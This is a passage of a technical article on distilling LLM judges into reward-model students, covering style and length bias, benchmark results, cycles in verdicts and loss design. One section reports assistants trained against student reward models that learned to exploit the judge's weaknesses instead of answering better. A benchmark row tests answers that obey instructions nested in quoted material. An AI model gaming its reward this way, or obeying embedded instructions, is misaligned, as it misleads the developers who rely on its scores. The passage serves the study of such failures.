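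The student trained on 1,000 prompts had already acquired almost all of its preference for elaborate answers, although its average scores near 50 in the last section made it look as if it had learned nothing. Training on the other 9,000 prompts mainly improved its ability to judge quality.

The student probably learns style first because stylistic differences are visible in almost every pair. Zhou and colleagues note that answers sampled independently often differ a lot in length, formatting and wording, which gives the student a shortcut. If the more elaborate answer wins 75% of the training pairs, a student that detects only elaborateness lowers its average loss from 0.693 to 0.562. An obvious factual error might identify the better answer 95% of the time but occur in only 5% of pairs. Learning to detect only such errors would lower the average loss by 0.025, about a fifth as much.

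The student also favors elaborate answers more consistently than the judge does. In this example, the judge prefers the elaborate answer in three pairs out of four, so the student reasonably gives it a 75% chance of winning each pair. The student therefore ranks the elaborate answer first every time and disagrees with the judge on a quarter of all pairs. This would happen even if the judge had no preference for style and elaborate answers tended to be better.

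The same 3B model, trained with the same loss on Skywork's pairs, has almost the same style bonus as GPT-4o (last row of the table). A student of this size with a scalar output therefore doesn't have to have a large style bonus. Skywork's pairs have different answers and different labels, and either could explain the difference.

Some of the student's bias is copied accurately from the judge, since judges favour style too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and prompted evaluators on pairs of answers built to differ in a single feature. The models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the more verbose one in 60.1%. When the feature was vagueness or jargon, they disagreed with human preferences more than half the time.

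Before distillation from judges became common, researchers had seen reward models exaggerate a bias in their labels. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7B reward models on three preference datasets and measured how closely the models' scores followed length across eight answers to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Longer answer wins | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
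|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange | Upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Prompts for a good and a bad answer | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

If scores and lengths follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.72 means that the longer answer scores higher in about 76% of pairs. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of the WebGPT labels. The same conversion gives 69% for Stack Exchange and 73% for RLCD, also well above the labels. None of these labels came from a prompted judge, so the study shows how reward models treat a slight skew toward longer answers, not how well they copy a judge. Such a skew is common, though. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that simply preferring the longer answer matches about 57% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena and in PRISM, another preference dataset.

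Singhal and colleagues also followed individual training pairs over several passes through the data. On most pairs, the reward model's margin stayed close to zero. When it favored the wrong answer by a large margin, that answer was nearly always the longer one. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between reward and length disappeared on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, but accuracy fell by eight or nine points. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

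### Trick answers, mathematics and code

The same students show a similar pattern on RewardBench.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 70.7 | 87.8 | 75.1 |
| Its student | 93.3 | 37.7 | 69.3 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.4 | 69.2 | 88.0 | 82.0 |
| Its student | 88.0 | 43.4 | 72.4 | 83.5 |
| 3B student of Skywork's own pairs and labels | 77.4 | 71.3 | 86.5 | 60.0 |

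GPT-4o and its student must disagree on at least a third of Chat Hard pairs. The student is right on only 37.7% of Chat Hard pairs, well below chance, so it tends to prefer the wrong answer rather than guess. A student that mostly rewards polish would do this, because the section includes well-written answers to slightly different requests. The student's loss of accuracy on Safety may have a similar cause, since refusals are usually short and plain, while answers that comply with dangerous requests can be long and neatly organised.

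On Reasoning, the student scores 5.9 points higher than GPT-4o. A 3B model probably did not learn to check mathematics and code better than its judge from general chat prompts. The judge was told not to explain its scores, which probably hurt it most on problems that need working out. The accidental formatting cues in the Reasoning section, described earlier, may have helped the student. The Skywork student's results support this explanation, since it has the smaller style bonus and scores 21 points lower on Reasoning.

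EvalBiasBench separates several weaknesses. In each of its pairs, the wrong answer has one particular kind of appeal.

| Bias tested | Appeal of the wrong answer | GPT-4o | Its student | Qwen3-14B | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | It is longer | 44.1 | 5.9 | 47.1 | 11.8 |
| Concreteness | It has more specific details | 100.0 | 50.0 | 96.4 | 21.4 |
| Empty reference | It discusses a text that the user forgot to include | 65.4 | 7.7 | 92.3 | 100.0 |
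| Content continuation | It continues the user's text instead of following the instruction | 95.8 | 66.7 | 95.8 | 50.0 |
| Nested instruction | It obeys a request inside the quoted material | 41.7 | 33.3 | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| Familiar knowledge | It repeats a well-known saying or fact | 79.2 | 25.0 | 66.7 | 75.0 |

Judging from the percentages, the benchmark has only 80 pairs, with 12 to 17 of each type, so small differences could easily be due to which pairs were chosen. The largest differences are too big for that. GPT-4o's student was right on only one of the 17 length pairs. GPT-4o itself was right on less than half of them, so the student reproduced a real weakness in the judge and made it much worse.

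The empty-reference row is harder to explain. One student got 1 of these 13 pairs right and the other got all 13, although both started from the same 3B model and the same set of prompts. All 13 pairs test whether a student rewards asking for the missing text, so a student will get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. Few of the 10,000 training prompts can have involved a missing text, and the verdicts on those few may have determined whether each student learned to reward asking for it. A student's behaviour in rare situations is therefore hard to predict from its judge's behaviour, even when the two usually agree.

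### Nearly equal answers

Many disagreements probably fall on pairs of answers that are hard to tell apart. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy on pairs of Reddit summaries for which human raters had recorded their confidence from 1 to 9. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, and the student was an 8B reward model trained on AI labels. As human confidence fell, both became less accurate, and a separate 70B reward model gave the two summaries in each pair closer scores.

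Falling accuracy doesn't prove that the judge and student disagree more, but we can estimate how often they agree from the size of the judge's score difference. Suppose the two models' score differences follow a joint normal distribution and the models agree on 90% of all pairs. If the judge's score difference on a pair is t standard deviations, the chance that the student agrees is Φ(3.08t).

| Judge's score difference, in standard deviations | Expected agreement |
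|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 1.0 | 99.9% |

On these assumptions, the closest quarter of the pairs would contain about 80% of the disagreements. The models would disagree on a third of that quarter and on fewer than 3% of the rest.

The judge's verdicts are also less reliable on close pairs. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, swapped the order of the two answers and found that GPT-4-Turbo was generally more likely to keep its preference when the models that wrote them differed more in quality. When Zhou and colleagues had Qwen3-14B score answers alongside lightly corrected versions, it often gave both the same or nearly the same score.

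Disagreements on close pairs do little damage in training, because by the judge's own standard the student has only picked the slightly worse of two similar answers. The exception is when two answers look alike but one is wrong. The two answers in RM-Bench's normal comparisons often differ by a single error, and GPT-4o's student is 8.6 points less accurate than GPT-4o on these comparisons.

The calculation also assumes that the student's errors have no pattern, which the results on style contradict. A developer can diagnose a student by checking the size of the judge's score difference where the two disagree. If the difference is small in most disagreements, the student is probably about as good a copy of the judge as the labels allow. Many disagreements with a large difference suggest that the student relies on a shortcut such as length.

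### Circular verdicts

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a student that gives each answer a single score can match at most two of the three verdicts, because scoring A above B and B above C also puts A above C.

Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens with answers from 20 chat models to AlpacaEval, a public test of instruction following. They examined the models in groups of three. They showed their judges each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

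| The three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps in quality | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clearly best, the other two similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two similar, the third clearly worst | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

The percentages are shares of instructions with inconsistent verdicts. A judge that chose at random for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of three verdicts are circular. GPT-3.5-Turbo comes close to that rate. GPT-4-Turbo is far more consistent, and is least consistent when all three models are similar.

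These rates give a rough ceiling on agreement. If a share c of all triples is circular, a scalar student must get at least one verdict in three wrong on each of them, so it can agree with the judge on at most

1 − c/3

of pairs. For GPT-4-Turbo, the unavoidable disagreement is between 1.3 and 2.8 points, and for GPT-3.5-Turbo it is 7 to 8 points. Overlapping cycles among many answers to the same prompt can force more. Even so, for a strong judge this is a small part of the roughly 10% disagreement that seems typical on familiar pairs, and much of it falls on close pairs that the student might have got wrong anyway.

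Order effects cause some of the cycles, but Xu and colleagues also found cycles where GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdicts in both orders. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced order effects but made cycles more common. A judge that reasons may therefore be slightly harder for a scalar student to copy, even if it is more accurate.

Soft labels impose a stricter condition. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A beating C must equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. If the judge gives A a 0.8 probability of beating B, and B the same probability of beating C, a student that matches both must give A 0.94 against C. A judge that gives 0.85 instead still ranks the three answers consistently, but no set of three scores can reproduce all of its probabilities. GPT-4-Turbo showed small departures of this kind even in its average verdicts on whole models. It rated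 two models equal, but gave one a 72% win rate against a third model and the other 68%. Under Bradley-Terry, those two rates should be the same.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, with 68% of answers involved in inconsistent verdicts from the judge Qwen2.5-Max. This can't be compared with the 4 to 8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo, because the paper counts answers instead of triples, in groups of seven per question, and treats a verdict that changes with the order of the answers as a tie. If A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C, all three answers count as inconsistent.

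Their study is more useful for showing what happens when a student can copy the judge's cycles. They trained a 7B model to read both answers and reply in words, and 64% of answers were involved in its inconsistent verdicts, close to the judge's rate. When they trained a second student without the verdicts that created the cycles, about a fifth of the training data, the rate fell to 50.5%. The second student agreed with people no less often than the first, at 67.1% against 66.5%. A scalar student therefore probably loses little of value by being unable to reproduce cycles.

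### Answers from newer models

Developers often keep using a student after the models it scores have changed. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how much this reduces accuracy. They combined three base models with three training methods to make nine evaluators, trained them on answers from four older models, and tested them on answers from five newer ones. On competition mathematics, the older models solved 17 to 26% of the problems and the newer ones 42 to 50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model.

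| Change, mathematics problems | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Older-trained evaluator, from older to newer answers | −6.2 to −0.9 points | −3.6 |
| Retraining on newer answers, tested on newer answers | +0.3 to +7.6 points | +4.1 |
| Retraining on newer answers, tested on older answers | −3.3 to +2.1 points | −1.1 |
| From familiar to unfamiliar questions | −10.2 to +0.6 points | −4.9 |

The first row could just mean that mistakes by better models are harder to spot. The second row is better evidence of ageing because it compares two evaluators on the same test, and the one trained on newer answers was more accurate in all nine cases. Unfamiliar questions lowered accuracy even more on average than newer answers did.

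These evaluators write their verdicts as text and learned from known correct answers instead of a judge's preferences, so a scalar student might lose accuracy on newer models' answers faster or more slowly. The study also measures accuracy, not agreement, and a prompted judge might also be worse at spotting newer models' mistakes. Still, the accuracy losses are large enough that agreement measured on last year's answers is a poor guide to agreement on this year's.

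### When an assistant trains against the student

Reinforcement learning makes this problem harder because the assistant's answers move towards whatever the student scores highly. Some overrating is inevitable. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9, an answer the student scores 3 standard deviations above average should be about 2.7 above average for the judge. In this simple picture, the student's score overstates the improvement, but the judge's score still rises. If the judge's score falls while the student's rises, the assistant must be producing answers on which the earlier relationship between the scores no longer holds.

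Liu and colleagues observed this with the students of gpt-oss-120b described earlier, which agreed closely with the judge on held-out answers. They used students with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to train three assistants. The students that didn't reason worked much like scalar reward models. Each read a single answer, and its reward was the average of the marks from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the student gave to each mark.

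Most of the assistants eventually earned the top mark from their student on new prompts. The judge's ratings of them rose at first, then kept falling as training went on. Larger students delayed the decline and usually allowed a higher peak, but none prevented it, and neither did a penalty for moving too far from the original assistant.

Agreement on the held-out answers did not predict which students would fail.

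| Student | Krippendorff's alpha with the judge | Did the judge's marks keep rising? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, given criteria written by the judge | 0.90 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning alone | 0.86 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, first trained on the judge's own reasoning | 0.86 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, first trained on the judge's own reasoning | 0.89 | Yes |

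The student with the highest alpha failed, while a 4B student with one of the lowest alphas kept raising its assistant's scores from the judge. Liu and colleagues read the output of their highest-scoring assistant and found that it had learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge, gpt-oss-120b, rather than give better answers. The student and judge were both wrong about these new answers, even though they agreed.

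The held-out answers couldn't reveal either problem because they came from models that had never trained against these students. To find out whether a student still agrees with its judge, a developer has to collect new answers from the assistant during training and have the judge score them. People also need to read some of these answers, in case the judge is making the same mistakes as the student.

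## Can a student be more accurate than its judge?

A student can be more accurate than its judge if the judge's mistakes follow no pattern that the student can learn, because training on many pairs averages such mistakes out. Mistakes that follow a visible feature, such as length, don't average out, and the student may make them more often than the judge. Several published students have outscored their judges, but most did so by a small margin, on one narrow test, or with help from something other than the judge's verdicts.

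### Random and patterned errors

Suppose a judge is right on 80% of pairs and its errors are random, so it has a 20% chance of picking the worse answer on every pair. Among training pairs in which one answer contains a factual error, the judge then picks the sound answer 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the student also gives the sound answer an 80% chance of winning, which means scoring it higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Any higher score puts the sound answer first, so with enough data the student ranks all of these pairs correctly. It agrees with the judge on only 80% of them because the judge is wrong on the other 20%.

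The same reasoning works for closer pairs. Let p be the probability that the better answer would win without the flips, and r the flip rate. With the flips, it wins with probability

p′ = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p)

which rearranges to

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½)

A flip rate of r multiplies the better answer's lead over even odds by 1 − 2r, so the lead stays positive as long as r is below 50%. When r is 20%, an answer that would have won 70% of comparisons wins 62%, and by the formula given earlier, the student needs 2.8 times as many pairs. At 45% it would need 100 times as many, and at 50% the labels would contain no information.

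When the flip rate is low, averaging a few verdicts removes most of the errors. A majority of three independent verdicts from this judge would be right 90% of the time, a majority of five 94%, and a majority of eleven 99%. The student rarely sees the same pair twice, but pairs that share a relevant feature act as repeated votes on that feature.

Now suppose that the judge makes all of its errors on pairs where the worse answer is much longer. These pairs are a quarter of the total, and the judge picks the longer answer on 80% of them, so its overall accuracy is still 80%. The student learns to pick the longer answer on these pairs every time, as with the elaborate answers in the previous section. It gets all of them wrong, so its overall accuracy is 75%, five points below the judge's.

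The table compares these cases with two others. It assumes unlimited data and a student that can recognise both quality and length.

| Where the judge makes its errors | Judge accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 20% of pairs of every kind | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| On 40% of the pairs in a group that makes up half the data | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| On 80% of the pairs in a group that makes up a quarter | 80% | 75% | 95% |
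| On all of the pairs in a group that makes up a fifth | 80% | 80% | 100% |

Whether a student corrects its judge's errors depends on the judge's error rate within each group of pairs that look alike to the student. The student corrects the errors if that rate is below one half and extends them to the whole group if it is above, much as the GPT-4o student described earlier did with long answers. The students with the highest agreement in this table are the least accurate.

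An error can repeat on every run and still count as random here. A judge might misread one sentence in a particular post every time it processes that post. Rerunning the judge wouldn't correct the mistake, but the student can average it out across other posts if no visible feature predicts it. When Lee and colleagues averaged PaLM 2 L's verdicts over 16 sampled sets of reasons instead of 4, its accuracy on summaries changed by at most 0.4 points. Most of its remaining errors were therefore repeatable, but the test can't show how many followed a pattern.

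### A bias that a scalar student cannot copy

Order effects are a systematic bias in the judge, but they can become random noise in the student's training labels. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 XS chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs, and in 99% of those it chose the second position. A scalar student scores each answer separately, without information about order, so it can't learn this bias. If the developer shuffles the answers before labelling, the better one comes second half the time, so a judge that always picks the second answer is right half the time.

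Shuffling the order of the answers is essential. If a verbose model's answers always came second, the judge's bias toward the second answer would give that model extra wins, and the student would learn to reward its style.

PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on 62.7% of pairs overall. If it did no better than chance on the 56% where it chose the same position after the responses were swapped, it must have agreed with people on about 79% of the rest. A student that learned the pattern behind those consistent verdicts and applied it to every pair could be far more accurate than the judge.

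Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's verdicts over both orders, which removed part of this bias before training. Where the two verdicts contradicted each other, the average was usually closer to 0.5. A soft label of 0.52 still counts as a full verdict in the judge's accuracy, but it trains the student only to rate the two answers as about equal. With soft labels, the student therefore learns mostly from the pairs on which the judge was consistent, which gives it another way to outscore the judge.

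### Students that outscored their judges

Lee and colleagues trained three students of the same size on different AI labels for the Reddit summaries.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the student |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS, detailed instructions and reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% |
| PaLM 2 L, short instructions, no reasoning | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| PaLM 2 L, detailed instructions and reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% |

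Two of the students were more accurate than the labels they learned from, by 3.7 and 1.8 points. As described earlier, though, the test sets differed. If the students' held-out set included close calls, as seems likely, it was the harder test, and their real advantage was larger than the table shows.

The last row fits the argument poorly, because the most accurate labels did not produce the most accurate student. This may be because a model often gives probabilities close to 0 or 1 after writing out its reasoning, so the labels contain less information about close calls. Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain it.

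People's preferences between the assistants cast some doubt on the students' accuracy figures. People preferred summaries from the assistant trained with the 74.2%-accurate student to those from the assistant trained with the 77.9%-accurate student, 59% to 41%. They also preferred an assistant that PaLM 2 XS had scored directly during training to one trained with that judge's own student, 60% to 40%, although the student had higher accuracy than the judge. Lee and colleagues suspect the second result is partly due to the student's training data going out of date as the assistant changed.

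The PaLM 2 XS result also gives a rough test of how random that judge's errors were. If every error were a random flip, an error rate of 37.3% would leave about a quarter of the signal, and 92,000 labels would be about as informative as 5,900 clean ones. In the learning-curve experiment described earlier, 5,000 labels were nearly enough for full accuracy. A student of this size reached 79.3% when trained on human labels, so with purely random errors the PaLM 2 XS student should have scored between 70% and 80%. It scored 66.4%, which suggests that many of the judge's errors followed patterns and that the student learned them.

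In *Beyond Correctness*, the study of search assistants, Zhou and colleagues compared their 14B student with its judge on 100 examples that one of the authors had labelled by hand. The student matched the author's labels on 91 examples, the judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) matched them on 85, and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched them on 87.

A six-point lead on 100 examples is weak evidence that the student is more accurate than the judge. The verdicts are yes or no, so whenever the student and judge disagree, exactly one of them matches the author's verdict. On the study's larger test set, they disagreed on 10% of examples. If they also disagreed on 10 of these 100, the student would have been right on eight and the judge on two. A split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time if both were equally accurate.

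Still, random error in the judge would explain part of the lead. Claude repeated its verdict on only 92% of examples, even at temperature zero. If every verdict has the same small chance of being a random error, that chance is about 4%, and a student that always gave Claude's usual verdict would match the author on about 88 examples. This would account for roughly half of the lead. The rest could come from repeatable errors that followed no pattern, or from luck.

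**Following instructions.** In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou and colleagues report students that were more accurate than both judges on IFBench, which tests whether an evaluator notices broken constraints.

| IFBench accuracy | GPT-4o as judge | Qwen3-14B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 50.8 | 54.2 |
| Student trained on bare verdicts | 50.2 | 52.5 |
| Student trained with the full recipe | 57.9 | 57.7 |

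The students trained only on verdicts scored slightly below their judges, so averaging out random errors was not enough to surpass the judges. In the full method, the judge also rewrites losing answers into better ones, scores the improvement, and writes its own answers for the student to imitate.

The rewriting can plausibly produce a student that is more accurate than the judge. When a model rewrites an answer to fix a specific fault, the new version is probably better, and the training label marks it as better whether or not the model could have spotted the difference in a blind comparison. People who write exam questions have a similar advantage because they already know the answers.

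GPT-4o was easy to beat on this benchmark because it scored barely above guessing. With only a few hundred pairs in the test, each score also has a 95% interval of about plus or minus five points. The full-recipe student did not beat GPT-4o in general. It scored 79.5 on RewardBench, where GPT-4o scored 82.4, and 61.1 on RM-Bench, where GPT-4o scored 67.6. On the EvalBiasBench pairs where the wrong answer is longer, the student was right 17.7% of the time and GPT-4o 44.1%.

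RewardBench's Reasoning section is the other place where these students scored well above GPT-4o. The plain student led by about 6 points, and the full-recipe student, which scored 87.4, led by 12. The formatting cues discussed earlier may also explain this larger lead.

**Outside labels.** In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained students on Skywork's existing answer pairs, keeping only those where the judge agreed with the Skywork label. With the full recipe, GPT-4o's student scored 83.6 on RewardBench, 1.2 points above its judge, and Qwen3-14B's student scored 84.5, 0.6 points above its judge. No other students in the paper beat their judges on RewardBench as a whole. On RM-Bench, the two students scored about 66, below both judges.

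The filter discards a pair whenever the judge disagrees with the Skywork label, so it removes systematic errors as well as random ones. The students' extra accuracy probably came partly from the Skywork labels, so this differs from outscoring a judge using its verdicts alone.

### When the errors concentrate on style

In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of label error on one dataset. They trained only the scoring layer of Llama 3.2 3B, using about 78,000 Skywork pairs. They kept the original labels, which they treat as human preferences, for 1 to 10% of the pairs and used machine labels for the rest. In the main experiment, they simulated the machine labeller by flipping 5, 10 or 20% of the original labels at random. In another, they used small reward models as labellers, whose errors they describe as concentrated on particular styles, involving verbosity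 and formatting. None of these labellers is a prompted judge, so the study is indirect evidence about distilling a judge.

Their analysis includes a compact version of the argument about averaging. If a training step uses N machine-labelled pairs, the expected squared error of its gradient is

B² + σ²/N

Here σ² is the variation in the gradient from pair to pair, and B is the distance between the average gradient under the machine labels and the average under correct ones. Adding labels shrinks σ²/N but leaves B unchanged. Frankel and colleagues call random flips unbiased, but strictly speaking these flips also make B larger than zero, because they pull every win probability towards one half. In an ideal student, this pull narrows the gaps between scores but preserves their order, whereas a bias towards long answers changes the order.

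In the paper's simulation of a fixed bias, the correct reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and the labeller uses slightly wrong weights. At the strongest bias tested, the geometry implies that the labeller ranks about 7% of pairs wrongly. A student trained only on its labels learns the same wrong weights, so with more labels its accuracy approaches about 93% but does not exceed it.

The results with real labellers are less tidy. Each student had human labels for 5% of the pairs.

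| Labeller | Labeller's accuracy | Student, human labels only | Student, all labels pooled | Student, ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Reward model from Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| Reward model from GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| Model with a random scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Students trained on human and machine labels that were simply pooled scored 2 to 11 points below the trained labellers. With the GPT-2 labeller, the student trained on both kinds of label was less accurate than one trained on the human labels alone.

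ABC-Align uses the human-labelled pairs to correct the machine labels. The labeller also judges those pairs, so the method can estimate B by comparing the gradients from the two sets of labels. In the idealised case with unlimited machine labels, the best weight for the correction is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where n is the number of human-labelled pairs in the training step and S is the part of the variation in their gradients that the machine labels can't account for. If the machine labels have little bias, a is close to 0 and the student learns almost entirely from them. If they are badly biased, a is close to 1 and the correction applies in full. With this method, the students outscored every labeller except the best one.

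Some of the improvement must have come from something other than correct machine verdicts, though. ABC-Align's labeller with a random scoring layer was right only half the time, yet the student trained with its verdicts was five points more accurate than the one trained on human labels alone. Whatever caused that gain may also have helped in the other rows.

The study also doesn't cleanly measure how much worse patterned errors are than random ones. In the main experiment, ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy with 1% human labels and a 20% flip rate. In a separate comparison with five times as many human labels and half the flip rate, it reached only about 68%. The experiments must differ in something other than label quality, so their accuracies can't be compared directly.

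In the hardest setting, no student beat its labels, even though the label errors were random flips. The machine labels were 80% accurate, ABC-Align's student scored 77%, and the students trained by other methods scored 70% or less. This is probably because the researchers trained only the scoring layer, which can only reweight features the model already computes. Averaging out the labeller's errors helps only if the student is capable of higher accuracy than the labels. A small student of a strong judge may not be capable of that, even if the judge's mistakes are random.

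Frankel and colleagues argue that most errors made by language-model judges are systematic, such as preferences for long answers and for their own writing, so removing them requires information from outside the judge. The evidence on style in the previous section supports this argument, but the balance of random and systematic errors will differ between judges and tasks.

A developer can check whether a student is more accurate than its judge by having people label only the pairs on which the two disagree. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, 1,000 pairs yield about 100 disagreements, and the student would need to be right on at least 61 of them to be convincingly more accurate. Sorting the disagreements by length and formatting would also show whether the student corrects the judge's mistakes on ordinary pairs but makes the judge's style errors worse.

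## What makes a student copy its judge more closely?

A student can become much more accurate when it learns from more than the judge's verdicts. With GPT-4o as the judge and the same 10,000 prompts and 3B student, a training recipe that passed on more than verdicts raised the student's RewardBench score from 70.3 to 79.5, compared with 82.4 for the judge. It is less clear how much of that gain comes from closer copying, because most studies report benchmark accuracy without checking how often the student and judge agree. In a study that did measure agreement, students matched the judge more closely when they were larger, learned from the judge's written reasoning and reasoned longer before scoring.

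### Soft labels and score margins

A hard label records which answer won, and a soft label also records how sure the judge was. Suppose the judge gives answer 1 a probability p of being better, and let d be the student's score for answer 1 minus its score for answer 2. The loss for the pair is then

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

Lee and colleagues used this cross-entropy loss for their PaLM 2 students. It reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss when p = 1. The table compares a hard label with a soft label of 0.6.

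| Score difference, d | Student's probability | Loss, hard label | Loss, soft label of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the student moves the two scores apart. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores, d, is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and rises as the gap widens further, so the student learns that the answers are close.

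Soft labels are most useful when the judge runs at temperature zero, because it then gives the same hard label whether it assigns an answer 60% or 99% probability. If the provider hides these probabilities, a developer can estimate them from repeated runs at a higher temperature, but with ten runs the typical error is about 15 percentage points when the true probability is 60%.

A scalar student trained on a label of 0.6 still ranks the same answer first every time. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) see this as a flaw when the labels come from people who disagree. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, they train a small group of reward models so that the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The same method could reproduce a judge whose verdicts vary between runs, though the developer would have to run several students.

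A judge that marks each answer gives a more direct measure of how much better one is. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou and colleagues asked their judges for marks from 1 to 10. Suppose one pair gets 8 and 6, and another gets 9 and 2. As hard labels the two pairs look identical, since the first answer wins both times. The researchers therefore trained the student to reproduce the margin:

loss = (d − m)²

d is the student's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other, and m is the same difference in the judge's marks. The next table shows the losses for a student that scores the answers 3 points apart in both pairs.

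| | Marks of 8 and 6 | Marks of 9 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's margin, m | 2 | 7 |
| Hard-label loss | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Soft-label loss above its minimum, with p = σ(m) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Squared-error loss | 1 | 16 |

The soft-label loss and the squared error are both lowest when d equals m, so perfect training would produce the same student with either. They differ in how they weight errors. The student is one point off on the first pair and four points off on the second. These errors add about the same amount to the soft-label loss, because σ(m) is already close to 1 for any large margin, but the second adds 16 times as much as the first to the squared error.

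Zhou and colleagues also tested other ways of using the marks on the same answer pairs. One treats the margin as a minimum, with the loss −log σ(d − m), which keeps falling as the student exceeds the margin. Another ignores the pairing and trains the student to predict each answer's mark.

| What the student learns from | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, RM-Bench | Qwen3-14B, RewardBench | Qwen3-14B, RM-Bench |
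|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdicts | 70.3 | 55.9 | 71.8 | 56.7 |
| Margin as a minimum | 70.4 | 56.3 | 72.8 | 60.2 |
| Soft labels | 71.6 | 56.8 | 72.5 | 57.9 |
| Squared error on the margin | 72.7 | 57.3 | 75.7 | 59.5 |
| Each answer's mark | 74.5 | 55.7 | 74.0 | 58.0 |

Using the marks nearly always helped, and it needed no extra judging because the judge had already given them. But the best method depends on the judge and the benchmark. With GPT-4o as the judge, predicting each answer's mark gave the highest score on RewardBench and the lowest on RM-Bench. The evidence for using the marks in some form is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular loss.

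A whole-number mark also leaves out the judge's uncertainty, since a judge that gives 7 and 8 similar probabilities still has to output one of them. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026), a study of combining several judges, found that using a judge's probabilities for all possible marks usually worked better than using the single mark it gave.

### Edited answers and language modelling

The plain students' main weakness was their preference for long and elaborate answers, which they could learn because the answers in a training pair often differed in style. Zhou and colleagues therefore had the judge create pairs with almost no difference in style:

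1. The judge writes its own answer to the prompt, as a model of good quality.
2. It compares the losing answer from an existing pair with its own and explains what is wrong with the loser.
3. It corrects the losing answer with as few changes as possible, keeping the structure and wording.
4. It marks the corrected version, with the original's mark and the editing conversation in view.

In the paper's example, a user asks how to get the last element of a Python list called L. The losing answer recommends `L[0]`, which gives the first element. The corrected version is the same sentence with `L[-1]`. Length and formatting can't help a student tell them apart, so it has to learn something about Python to lower its loss.

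Giving the judge the original mark in step 4 raised the student's RewardBench score from 75.8 to 78.7. Without it, Qwen3-14B often gave the two versions equal or nearly equal marks. The researchers also discarded pairs where the correction raised the mark too little. The exact cutoff made little difference: with the full recipe, minimum gains between one and four points all gave scores of 79 to 80.

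The last part of the recipe is a second training task, in which the student learns to predict the judge's answers word by word while it learns to score. For this task, it keeps its original layer for predicting the next word alongside the new scoring layer. If the judge's weights are open and the two models share a vocabulary, the student also learns to match the judge's probabilities for each next word.

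This is a form of regularisation, meaning a constraint that stops a model from fitting its training data too narrowly. Training only on scores can overwrite pretraining knowledge that isn't needed to score the training pairs. A student that must still predict a correct explanation of list indexing has to keep the features that represent list indexing, and the scoring layer can then use them. The benefit depends on how much weight this task gets. With GPT-4o as the judge, giving it 10, 20 or 30% of the total loss produced RewardBench scores of 78.2, 79.5 and 76.0, compared with 76.8 without it. The researchers seem to have chosen the weight on the same benchmarks they report, which inflates the final score a little.

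The following table shows the results of adding the parts one at a time, with GPT-4o as the judge. The last two columns use the earlier model of RM-Bench, in which q is how strongly quality affects a model's choices and b is its bonus for elaborate style.

| Recipe | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | q | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdicts | 70.3 | 55.9 | 13.6 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| With score margins | 72.7 | 57.3 | 19.0 | 0.30 | 1.11 |
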